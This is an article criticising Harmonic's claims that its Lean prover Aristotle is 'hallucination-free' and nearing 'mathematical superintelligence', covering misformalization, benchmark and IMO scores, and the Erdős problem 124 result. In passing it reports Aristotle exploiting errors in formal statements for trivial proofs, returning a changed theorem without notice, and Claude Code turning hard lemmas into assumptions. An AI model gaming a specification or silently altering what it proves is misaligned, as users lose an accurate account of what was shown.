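# Criticism of Harmonic's claims about "mathematical superintelligence"

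## What Harmonic claims, and what a machine-checked proof guarantees

Harmonic is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, founded in 2023 by Tudor Achim, its chief executive, and Vlad Tenev, who runs the stock-trading company Robinhood. Its goal is "mathematical superintelligence" (MSI). Harmonic has worded this goal in several ways, but the core is an AI that does mathematics better than any human and whose answers a computer has verified. Its system, Aristotle, writes proofs that a computer can check, and Harmonic's other claims depend on what that checking guarantees. Critics have questioned how much it guarantees and what Aristotle's contest and benchmark scores measure. They have also asked whether the word "superintelligence" fits, and what Harmonic really solved in November 2025, when it announced a solution to one of the many problems posed by the mathematician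 Paul Erdős.

Aristotle writes in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A mathematician using Lean states a claim in exact syntax, then writes a proof in which every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" becomes `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`, which means that for every natural number n there is a prime p larger than n. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, and a proof that passes is a formal proof. Translating a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical language into Lean is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI does it. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs from what its author meant, so a valid proof of it proves the wrong thing. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems on which most Lean work builds. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing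 proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning.

### How Aristotle works

Harmonic described the system in a technical report, *Aristotle* (2025). It has three parts.

The first is a search for Lean proofs. A large language model is given what remains to be proved and proposes the next line or lines of Lean. Lean runs them, which may close the goal or split it into several smaller goals. A goal is proved if any one proposed move works, but a move works only if every goal it leaves is also proved. The search therefore picks the most promising move and tries the hardest of the resulting goals first. It can also try to prove the negation of any goal, which is how Aristotle refutes statements. Harmonic trains the model on the proofs that its searches find.

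For harder theorems, a second part of the system plans the proof. A language model writes an informal proof in English, breaks it into a chain of short lemmas and translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. The model uses Lean's error messages to correct these statements, and the search then tries to prove the lemmas. If the main theorem is still unproved, the model revises the list, keeping whatever has been proved, and the process repeats. Harmonic's researchers call this "a noisy process" and expect gaps in the English proofs and mistakes in the lemma statements. A badly translated lemma may be unprovable, or true and useless, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

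The third part handles plane geometry outside Lean. It derives new facts about a diagram from known ones, using a fixed set of rules and some algebra.

There is a good argument for building a system this way. Harmonic said in its founding statement that language models are "often as confident about wrong answers as they are about right ones". More computing power does not fix this by itself, because keeping the most convincing of ten thousand English proofs selects for persuasiveness rather than correctness. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about a competing formalization system, cites a Google DeepMind finding that of 200 AI-generated candidate solutions to Erdős problems graded as correct or incorrect, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". When a kernel checks the proofs, a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. Harmonic can run ten times as many attempts without leaving people ten times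 as many bad proofs to weed out, and nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the answer. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a combinatorics paper that used Aristotle, similarly says that because Lean checks the end product, automation changed the mathematicians' productivity but not the "trust model".

### The "hallucination-free" claim

In a July 2025 press release, Harmonic went further and called Aristotle the only AI model "built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". "Only" is hard to defend, because Harmonic's own technical report discusses two other systems that produce formal proofs, DeepMind's AlphaProof and ByteDance's Seed-Prover. Harmonic also contrasted Aristotle with "language-based AI prone to hallucinations", although Aristotle is built on a pretrained language model, which hallucinates like any other. The difference is that Lean's kernel rejects invalid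 proofs. At most, "hallucination-free" describes the Lean proofs that pass this check, and only relative to the formal statements they prove.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and describes increasingly strict checks for the first. The weakest is a pair of blue ticks in the editor. The next is a command that lists every axiom a proof relies on, which exposes a hidden `sorry`. In the strictest, a trusted person writes the statement, and a separate tool rebuilds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel or an independent checker, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", together with code written to deceive. Even with the strictest check, one remaining risk is human error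 in the statement.

Yury Kudryashov, who works for Harmonic and helps maintain Mathlib, warned users about the same thing when the company opened Aristotle to outside programmers. In *Discussion thread for Aristotle API*, Kudryashov (2025) told them that Aristotle "is happy to exploit bugs in your formalizations" and that a very short proof of a difficult problem may mean that the assumptions contradict each other. Such a proof is valid but worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

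Users in that thread soon gave examples. Yoh Tanimoto submitted a lemma from one of his papers that held "for sufficiently large M", meaning for every M beyond some M₀. Aristotle translated this as "there exists M", which requires only a single M. Tanimoto got the right theorem, with a proof, only after rewriting the English to make both quantifiers explicit.

Siddhartha Gadgil wanted a theorem guaranteeing that a function has a zero near a point where it is almost zero, given certain bounds on its derivatives. ChatGPT wrote a proof, and after a day and a half Aristotle returned a Lean version that compiled. But the formal theorem had an extra hypothesis that restricted it to spaces of equal dimension, which made it useless for his purpose. He discovered this by asking ChatGPT to compare the two statements and then checking for himself. Alex Best of Harmonic replied that ChatGPT's proof had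 confused left and right inverses and was valid only in the restricted case, so Aristotle had been right to add the assumption. Catching that error was a real success for formalization, but Gadgil had received a proof of a different theorem from the one he asked for, without any notice of the change. Best promised to make such changes clearer. A later run dropped the extra hypothesis, but the new theorem stated only that a certain iteration converges, not that it converges to a zero.

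The English explanation can also differ from the Lean proof, because Lean's check does not compare the two. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the researchers took a draft proof from ChatGPT and had Aristotle formalize all the results. They noticed only afterwards that the draft's argument needed a central map to be an injection, and it was not. This was confusing, since Lean had already accepted the formal proof. They translated the Lean back into English and found that Aristotle had substituted a different map that worked, so the theorem was true and the formal proof was sound even though the draft proof was wrong.

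### The k most frequent numbers

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes a test on small programs from the VERINA benchmark, each paired with a formal specification of what the program should do. One program takes a list of numbers and returns the k most frequent. Its specification requires the results in order of decreasing frequency, with ties ordered by which number appears earlier in the input.

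Aristotle tried to prove that the program always meets its specification, then switched to proving the negation and gave the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2 as a counterexample. In this list, 4 and 1 occur twice each and 2 occurs once, so the right answer is 4 and 1, and most people would accept them in either order. The specification accepts only 4 followed by 1, because 4 comes first in the list, but the program presumably returns 1 followed by 4.

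This is what a tool like Aristotle should do. A programmer who tested only lists without ties would have missed the problem, and anyone can confirm the counterexample without trusting Aristotle. But the refutation shows only that the program and specification disagree, not which of them is wrong. Harmonic first listed the result as a proof that the algorithm "has a bug", and further down explained that the specification was "incorrectly stated". The formal result is the same under either description, so choosing between them took a person who knew what "most frequent" was supposed to mean.

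The mistake also came to light only because it made the claim false. Suppose the specification had instead mistakenly left out frequency and asked only for k different numbers from the list. The program does return k different numbers, so Aristotle would have proved the claim and Lean would have accepted the proof, but the programmer's certificate would not have covered frequency.

The published proof uses a command called `negate_state`, which replaces the goal with its negation. In a definition that a user posted from Aristotle's output in November 2025, the command does this with `admit`, another name for `sorry`. The file therefore contains a deliberate gap, and the theorem at the top still states the opposite of what Aristotle showed. A user who wants a clean refutation has to state the negation as a separate theorem and move the proof there.

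The other is `native_decide`. Lean's kernel normally works through a calculation itself, but with `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result through an added axiom. This is much faster, but according to the Lean Language Reference, it makes the proof depend on the compiler and on any library code that substitutes a fast implementation for the official definition. If the implementation and the definition disagree, a user can "prove" something false, and the external checkers cannot examine such proofs. *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) argues that users were trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", which made the feature nearly useless as a basis for trust.

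This matters for long computations that nobody will repeat, but much less for a list of five numbers, which a reader can count by hand. Lean's developers have since made the dependence easier to see by showing each native computation as a separate named axiom, a change announced in *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026). Harmonic's engineers acknowledged that users often ask them to replace `native_decide` and suggested a way to make Aristotle avoid it.

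### Harmonic's reply

Harmonic's staff do not dispute that the guarantee is conditional. An employee posting as maxwells-daemon put this most clearly in January 2026, in a Hacker News discussion under cod1r's post *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*. The employee wrote that once a proof is in Lean there is "no doubt that the proof is correct", with the caveat "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". Asked how anyone could be sure the formalization was correct, the employee said that for announced results such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the company writes the formal statements by hand and inspects the proofs. The technical report confirms this for the 2025 contest.

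Other participants thought the worry overblown. A statement is usually a few lines long, while its proof may run to thousands, so the statement is far easier to read carefully. A mathematics professor in the thread agreed that statements in discrete mathematics are easy to formalize, but added that geometry and topology are harder. This seems right and is the best answer to the objection. It works well when Mathlib already defines every term in the statement.

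It works less well at the research frontier, where someone has to write the definitions first. Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, formalized a new theorem about charged plasma using several AI tools, including Aristotle. Mathlib lacked the concepts to state the theorem, so the project needed 28 new definitions. After the proof was complete, an expert reviewer found that one of them did not match its intended meaning. Another of the tools, Anthropic's Claude Code, kept turning difficult lemmas into assumptions. At one point the main theorem had 42 hypotheses, compared with 12 in the final version, and Lean accepted the proof throughout. To address Kudryashov's worry about contradictory assumptions, Ilin separately proved that some solution satisfies all 12 hypotheses at once.

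Careful users of Aristotle formalize the final statement themselves, which is sound practice, but a system that needs this precaution falls short of "hallucination-free". In a post reproduced in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Terence Tao described how Boris Alexeev did this when using Aristotle on Erdős problem 367, "to guard against AI exploits".

### Aristotle in use

Lean users mostly liked Aristotle, though they had complaints. Sharpe (2026), in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, found it faster than he was at filling in `sorry`s on simple tasks. Ilin, who kept the fullest tally, reported that Aristotle proved 111 of 220 submissions in March 2026, disproved 28, returned 66 with gaps remaining and failed on 15. Proving half is a respectable rate for lemmas from a research project, and Ilin learned from the 28 refutations which of his intended lemmas were false.

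Aristotle had more difficulty with whole theorems. Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gave it the "grasshopper" problem from the 2009 IMO. After about eight hours it had verified four helper lemmas and left the main theorem as a `sorry`. The accompanying summary stated that the proof was incomplete and identified the missing step, a global counting argument. Lau warns against checking only that a file compiles. In June 2026, *LeanMarathon* reported that Aristotle had failed on two research papers after tens of hours, while the paper's own system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, formalized all seven target theorems. The system's developers are not neutral judges of a rival, but a failure to finish is hard to misreport.

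Aristotle's reliability was uneven in its first months. One user waited about a day for two jobs that both failed without any output, and Harmonic's Vikram Shanker apologized for instability as usage grew. When users objected that Aristotle's proofs relied on an automated tactic in a way that made them fragile, Harmonic's engineers changed the behavior in December 2025.

The most persistent complaint was that the proofs were hard to read. Sharpe gave an example in which Aristotle took five lines to prove a fact that he could prove in two. Kim Morrison, who fed it a group theory textbook item by item, was impressed by the results but regretted that the proofs were "merely true". Chen Ling was delighted when Aristotle corrected his faulty formalization of a claim related to Schur numbers and then proved the claim in more than 450 lines, but he reported that he still had no idea how the proof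 worked.

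## Do contest and benchmark scores show research ability?

Until Harmonic opened Aristotle to outside programmers, the main evidence of the system's ability was its test scores. Harmonic reported results on MiniF2F, a set of school and competition problems, in 2024 and on the IMO in July 2025. In December 2025 it reported results on VERINA, a benchmark of small programs with formal specifications. None of these tests research ability, so the scores support Harmonic's claim to be approaching mathematical superintelligence only if skill at such problems carries over to research.

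### MiniF2F

MiniF2F has 488 problems from high-school competitions and from high-school and undergraduate courses. Each is a formal statement that a system has to prove. The original benchmark divides them evenly into a validation set, which developers can consult while they build a system, and a test set, which they hold back for the final score. Harmonic rewrote the problems in Lean 4, the current version of Lean, and randomly split them into new sets of 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing.

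In its founding announcement, Harmonic reported that Aristotle solved 83% of problems when it could hand simple subproblems to outside computer algebra software, and 63% when it had to write the whole proof in Lean. Only the lower figure fits the company's promise of verified answers, because the higher one depends on trusting the algebra software. A month later Harmonic announced 90%, again using outside software, but gave no new figure for Lean alone.

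Harmonic did not specify which problems the 90% refers to, but they are probably those in the validation set. Its first post compared Aristotle with earlier systems on that set. Its second described the IMO problems in the set and assured readers that Harmonic had not trained on it.

Either set has only 48 problems, so each problem is worth about 2 percentage points. The month's rise from 83% to 90% means 43 problems solved instead of 40. Scores also depend on which problems happened to be in the set. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), estimates this variation, where p is the share solved and n is the number of problems. For the 83% score, it is √(0.83 × 0.17/48), or about 5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 72% to 94%. If both scores come from the same 48 problems, the choice of problems affected them equally and the improvement may well be real, but three problems are too few to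 measure its size.

Harmonic had good reasons for changing the benchmark. Many of the formal statements were wrong, and several had become trivial or impossible to prove. The original also had no training set, so researchers typically trained on the validation problems. Harmonic wanted to test Aristotle on problems it had not seen. Harmonic published the revised set and invited corrections.

The changes still make the score hard to compare with earlier ones. Repairing an impossible statement makes a higher score possible, while repairing a trivial one removes an easy point, and the net effect on 48 problems is unknown. Testing Aristotle on the original test set would not have been a sound alternative, because the new training set holds 80% of all the problems and so should contain about 196 of the original 244 test problems. A fair comparison would have required running the older systems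 on the revised problems, but Harmonic cited results from those systems' own papers.

The second post also shows Aristotle producing a Lean proof for a hard problem from the 2001 IMO. The prompt included a complete English proof, as Harmonic made clear, so the example demonstrates translation into Lean rather than problem-solving.

### The 2025 IMO

IMO contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth 7 points, and in 2025 a gold medal required 35 points, equivalent to five perfect solutions. On 28 July 2025, in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Harmonic announced formal proofs of five of the six problems. It published the proofs in full and said they "did not require human checking".

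OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced the same score days earlier, with proofs in English, and much of the criticism of Harmonic's result was first made in response to theirs. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University who works on formalization, discussed Harmonic by name in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an opinion article for Scientific American. One of her objections applied to AI models in general, which often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. She compared this to letting several students work separately and hand in only their best answer. She also objected that people had to rewrite the questions to suit the models from Harmonic and ByteDance, which both used Lean, and that these models "still needed days".

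Harmonic's technical report, *Aristotle*, supports much of this. The company ran a model with more than 200 billion parameters and many copies of the lemma-planning process in parallel. When a problem remained unsolved, it retrained the model on records of the failed attempts and tried again. Aristotle therefore had many attempts at each problem, although Lean's kernel, not the model, determined which ones succeeded. The main text gives neither the running time nor the total computation, so it does not answer Riehl's point about days.

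ByteDance's results show how much search time can matter. After three days, its system had four full solutions and part of a fifth, for which ByteDance Seed (2025) reported an IMO-certified score of 30 points, a silver medal. With further searching, it proved all of the first five problems. Aristotle also proved five, but without knowing how long it searched, a reader cannot tell which of ByteDance's two results is the right comparison.

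Every 2025 IMO problem outside geometry asked contestants to determine something, such as the smallest constant for which an inequality always holds, and then prove the answer. A Lean theorem has to state what is to be proved, so someone or something must supply the answer before the question can be rewritten in Lean. On the night of the announcement, Joseph Myers, who publishes Lean versions of IMO problems, asked in the forum thread *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025) whether Aristotle had received the problems "in easy mode, with the answer included".

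The technical report largely answers him. A language model with some programming tools proposed the answers, such as the constant 4 in Problem 3. Aristotle then had to prove that the proposed answer was right, which would have been impossible if it were wrong. This is a reasonable way to handle such questions, and it meant people did not need to give the system the answers.

The comparability of Harmonic's result is harder to defend, because the company used its own Lean statements of the problems. Before the contest, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warned that teams could try several formal versions of a question until they found one that suited their machine. His comment is in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), another thread on the Lean forum. There is no evidence that Harmonic did this. But Myers offered a common set of Lean statements in *IMO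 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025), and said that entrants reporting Lean results without a shared version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

Terence Tao argued more broadly that contest results depend on test conditions. In a thread reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), he imagined an olympiad whose team leaders could change the rules. They might give students days per question, reword the problems, allow computer algebra and proof assistants, let the team share partial progress, or submit only the best of six solutions. A team that might miss a bronze medal under normal conditions could then reliably reach gold. Tao said he was not speaking about any single result and would not comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been disclosed in advance.

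He wrote this before Harmonic's announcement, but several of the changes he described apply to Aristotle's run. Aristotle was given reworded problems, used a proof assistant and, by Riehl's account, had days to work. Retraining also let lemmas from one of its parallel attempts help another. The changes apply less to the two English-language systems, from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI said that its model read the official problems and kept to the contest's time limits. Davis and Marcus wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Google's system took the exam under the same conditions as the students, though Google did use parallel attempts and general hints about IMO problems.

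On 19 July the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said of all the AI entrants that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing used, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Riehl quoted that part of his statement. In the full version, which a user posted in Jiang's thread, Dolinar added that correct proofs are valid whether students or AI models produce them. Harmonic has strong evidence that its proofs are correct, since anyone can download them and run them through Lean. The only evidence about its methods is its own account, in which translating the problem statements was the "only human formalization step".

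Riehl made a similar distinction. She objected to comparing Aristotle with students, but she called formal proofs, the kind Harmonic produces, "uniquely trustworthy" and argued that people should demand them from AI when accuracy matters.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for ranking AI systems against each other, because almost all high-school students would still score close to zero even with nearly all of the extra help. That seems right, since a few extra days would not enable an ordinary student, or an AI system from a few years earlier, to prove five IMO problems. The article also expected Harmonic's result to be less interesting than OpenAI's because Harmonic's system was less general, though impressive for a much smaller company.

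The difficulty of the problems matters more for judging research ability. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five problems that the AI systems solved at 25 or below, and the sixth, which none of them solved, at 50. DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 from the 2024 contest. Epoch AI therefore said that Harmonic could not claim to have solved a new IMO problem harder than any AlphaProof had solved. The 2025 exam happened to have no problems rated between 25 and 50, and Aristotle might have been able to solve one rated 40.

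Public models did nearly as well. Davis and Marcus cite a report by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who solved the same five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro using a multi-step procedure, though two of the prompts included problem-specific hints. Their later paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describes a version that also worked with Grok-4 and GPT-5. Aristotle differed from these systems in that its proofs were in Lean.

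Harmonic sees signs of originality in the proofs themselves. Problem 3 concerns functions f on the positive integers that satisfy a divisibility condition. Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1, which the problem does not mention, and Harmonic compared this to a human mathematician introducing a new definition. The definition is less original than it sounds, because the standard solution already involves asking which primes have f(p) greater than 1. In Epoch AI's outline of that solution, an early step is to show that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

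### VERINA

In December 2025, Harmonic reported that Aristotle had proved 160 of VERINA's 189 entries correct (84.7%) and refuted another 23, resolving 183 in total (96.8%).

Harmonic put the larger number in its headline, which is defensible because false claims have no proof. With 23 false entries, no system could have proved more than 166, or 87.8%. The right answer to a false entry, such as the misstated "k most frequent" specification, is a counterexample. But 84.7% is the figure to compare with the scores of models that received credit only for proofs. The refutations also mean that about one entry in eight had a faulty program or specification.

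The title of the post, *Aristotle Learns to Code*, overstates what the test measured. The VERINA benchmark covers generating code together with specifications and proofs, but Aristotle wrote only the proofs. Harmonic's Vikram Shanker was careful to specify "the verification part" when he announced the result to Lean users in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025). One reader, Xue (2025), also noted in *Aristotle writing rust?* that the test seemed to cover only proof-writing, and estimated that the programs were on the scale of 100 lines.

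Harmonic compared Aristotle with the language models that VERINA's creators had tested when they launched the benchmark, about six months earlier. Models improve quickly, so the comparison does not show how Aristotle stood against the best models of December 2025. Logical Intelligence, a rival company, later reported in *Aleph Prover* that its own system scored 100% on VERINA. It also reported that on 100 tasks from real-world software, Aristotle scored 69% and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro scored 65%. Logical Intelligence has an obvious interest in such comparisons, but if the numbers are right, Aristotle beat a general model on realistic work by four tasks, which is within the standard error.

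VERINA and MiniF2F at least specify the statement to be proved. When Aristotle also writes the statement, a high score can hide misformalizations. *From 67% to 97%: When Your Theorem Prover Proves the Wrong Theorem* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a user's test in which Aristotle produced complete, compiling proofs for 97.6% of 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook.

### From solved problems to research

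Buzzard gave the best-known reason for doubting that olympiad results are strong evidence of research ability. He wrote that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate "clutching my IMO gold medal", he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". He wrote this nine days before Harmonic announced its result, in reply to a suggestion that OpenAI's system would be useful to researchers, but the point applies equally to Aristotle. He called it an open question whether systems that could solve problems with high-school techniques would progress to problems that demand a deep understanding of modern research, and said he had no opinion on the answer.

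The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought such obstacles might soon be overcome, and warned only against reading too much into one impressive result. Davis and Marcus observed that many leading mathematicians did well in such contests but many did not, and that contest skills are far from the most important ones in research.

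Andy Jiang, who had started the thread, partly disagreed with Buzzard, arguing that a gold medalist who was always available and did not mind having their time wasted could still settle small questions that come up in research. Myers replied that researchers often do not know exactly which lemma they need, and that the lemma and the larger argument change together. Judging by Ilin's later experience with the plasma theorem, both were right. Aristotle was a useful assistant of the kind Jiang described, but the questions it worked on had to come from people and other tools.

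Harmonic also had some evidence from work other than contests. According to the technical report, during training Aristotle proved several theorems that were missing from Mathlib, including the Gauss–Lucas theorem, which relates the zeros of a polynomial to those of its derivative. It also found four false exercises in the Lean version of Tao's analysis textbook and proved all the others it received. These tasks are closer to a mathematician's daily work than olympiad problems are, but mathematicians already knew the theorems.

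In 2025, the scores were good evidence that Aristotle could prove short, precisely stated claims given enough computing time, but they could not be used to tell whether it could prove something no mathematician had proved before. Testing that required an open problem, and in November 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved one.

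## Erdős problem 124 and what counts as solving an open problem

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the thousands of questions that Paul Erdős left behind, on a website that marks each one open or solved. "Open" there sometimes means only that Bloom knows of no solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier.

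In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician with access to a beta version of Aristotle, ran it on problem 124. Aristotle reportedly took six hours to return a complete Lean proof. Alexeev posted the result on the problem's page and wrote that he believed the theorem was a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page".

Vlad Tenev announced the result on X, describing the problem as nearly 30 years old and citing a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li as its source. "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute," he wrote, as quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025). Within a day, Bloom pointed out that the proof was correct but the problem in the 1996 paper was harder.

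### The easy version and the hard one

The question in Problem 124 is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on), powers of 4 and powers of 7, with each power used at most once. The number 1 can be used up to three times, because it is a power of all three bases.

In general, choose different bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

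The easy version is the claim that all sufficiently large integers are sums of distinct powers of these bases, where 1 counts as a power. Bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The claim is false without the condition, an observation credited to Carl Pomerance in the 1996 paper.

The hard version allows only powers from dᵏ upward, where k is at least 1, which excludes 1 itself. It also requires that the bases have no common factor greater than 1. If every base were even, for example, every allowed power would be even, and no odd number could be written as a sum of them. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page that states the problem in Lean, lists the two versions separately. It credits the easy one to Alexeev "using Aristotle" and gives the hard one as a conjecture of Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li.

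The easy version follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, applied to the list of all the powers in increasing order, repeats included. If each term is at most one more than the sum of the earlier terms, every positive integer is a sum of distinct terms. To see why, suppose the terms so far can make every number from 0 to their sum, S. Adding the next term, x, to each of those numbers makes every number from x to x + S. If x is at most S + 1, the two ranges leave no gap, so the terms can now make every number from 0 to x + S.

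For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins like this:

| Next power | Sum of earlier powers | Largest next power that leaves no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 16 | 26 | 27 |
| 27 | 42 | 43 |

These nine powers add up to 69, and every whole number from 1 to 69 is a sum of some of them. For example, 60 = 27 + 16 + 9 + 7 + 1.

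It remains to show that the pattern never breaks. Let x be the next power on the list. For each base d, the powers already used are 1, d, d², ..., dᵐ⁻¹, and their sum is (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). The first unused power, dᵐ, is at least x, so that sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By assumption, the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the earlier powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires.

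That is the whole proof, and it covers every positive integer, not just the large ones. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had already proved the case of 3, 4 and 7, but the general statement was new.

The argument fails for the hard version, which removes the 1s. The list for these bases then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of distinct terms gives 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The hard question is whether such gaps eventually stop, and Aristotle's proof does not address it.

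### How mathematicians received the proof

On 30 November, in the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom called the solution "quite easy and short in hindsight" and put it on the level of competition problems, where AI had already done well. He thought it should be judged on a par with those successes "rather than anything new".

The proof above supports his view of the difficulty, with one qualification that Bloom himself had made on the problem's page. He guessed that a contestant given this problem would produce a similar proof, because contestants expect a short solution to exist. People working on an open problem can't assume that. His first reaction was that if something so simple worked, the 1996 paper would surely have included it. Normally this would have made him suspect a hidden error, but here Harmonic's approach worked as intended, and he accepted the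 proof because it was in Lean, "so clearly it just works".

Bloom also said that Aristotle had solved the easier of two questions. Erdős asked the easier one on its own in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and in two of them "omitted a key hypothesis", which turned it into a consequence of Brown's criterion. The missing hypothesis restricted which powers may be used, so leaving it out made the problem easier. Bloom speculated that Erdős knew the easy argument and miswrote the question in 1997. But Bloom also found it strange that the 1996 paper did not mention the argument, and took this as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

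He added that the problem might have appeared in a competition and so in Aristotle's training data. He gave no example, and outsiders could not check because Harmonic's training data is private. In the same thread, TongKe Xue congratulated Harmonic and asked which proof in that data was most similar to the new one. Xue wanted to know whether Aristotle had become better at proving things or had a larger store of known facts. Either would be an achievement, but only the first would help much with a problem unlike any solved before.

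Finally, Bloom objected to the phrase "open for 30 years", which suggests 30 years of failed attempts. He had not tried the problem himself, "just writing it on the site and then moving on". But a mathematician commenting on the problem's page remembered thinking about it briefly and missing the connection, which now seemed obvious.

The argument was easy, but there is no record of anyone making it before. Tao wrote that nobody noticed the weaker problem followed from Brown's criterion until Alexeev applied Aristotle, which "autonomously located" a solution within hours. People had chosen the problem and written the formal statement but gave no hints about the proof.

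Before "everyone goes crazy", Kevin Buzzard wrote, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the Lean statement was right, and someone should search the literature for an earlier solution. If the proof passed both checks, he wrote, this was "a very rare event" and a bigger deal than solving a random question from an obscure paper. He wrote this before Bloom's assessment appeared on the forum, and later recommended Bloom's comments for putting the work in perspective.

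By that test, the result falls somewhere in between. The literature search found no earlier proof. The Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997, but Buzzard had asked whether it represented Erdős's idea. If Bloom's speculation is right, it did not. Unlike in an ordinary misformalization, the mistake, if there was one, was in the original English.

Buzzard also saw the result as further reason to fill the gaps in Mathlib's definitions. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, for instance, is that two quantities associated with an elliptic curve are equal, and at the time Mathlib had no definition of either.

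He also noted that the proof was very short, and thought it unlikely that most interesting problems have very short solutions. He cited a theorem of logic showing that some statements are enormously shorter than their shortest proofs. James E. Hanson replied that such statements tend to be artificial, and that nothing rules out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's last theorem. If Hanson is right, a sustained search for short proofs could occasionally settle a problem that people care about.

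### How Alexeev and Harmonic described it

Alexeev accepted the correction almost immediately. He said Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem, with an olympiad-style proof, but not "the" version. He agreed that the 1996 problem was still open and supported Bloom's plan to keep it listed that way.

Harmonic was less careful on its news page, which the mathematical physicist John Baez quoted as saying that Aristotle had helped "solve and formally verify multiple open Erdos problems, which had been unsolved for decades". Baez counted three such problems. For one, problem 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. The other two had correct proofs, but Harmonic did not mention on the page that problem 124 had a harder version, or that Bloom considered both problems easy.

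Tenev's sentence about superintelligence is a forecast, so a single result could not refute it, but this result gave it little support. Aristotle had already proved competition problems in July, and problem 124 was about as difficult. This time, though, nobody had told the system or the person running it that a short proof existed.

### Between solved and unsolved

Joseph Myers argued in the same thread that AI had shown "solved or unsolved" to be too crude a division. A problem listed as unsolved may have a forgotten solution from decades ago, may follow almost immediately from a known result, or may be one that nobody has spent much time on. The problem as literally worded may also be much easier than the one intended, and a small change would restore the difficulty. Each of these applies to some Erdős problems, and all but the forgotten solution seem to apply to problem 124. Myers concluded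 that the easier unsolved problems overlap in difficulty with the harder competition problems.

Bloom suggested testing an AI on every problem in DeepMind's collection of formally stated conjectures as of a fixed date, then reporting all the successes, failures and faulty statements. This would provide context that announcements of single successes lack. When Andy Jiang asked why nobody was running Aristotle on the entire list, Bloom replied that people probably were, at several hours per problem. He expected the AI of the time to have nothing new to contribute on almost all of the problems.

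Google DeepMind later came close to what Myers had proposed. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, its best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems that had formal statements, or about 2.5%. This result does not measure Aristotle, since it came from a different system six months later, but it suggests how unrepresentative one solved problem can be.

The problems AI has solved also vary greatly in difficulty. For an Epoch AI benchmark, Bloom selected 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that caliber.

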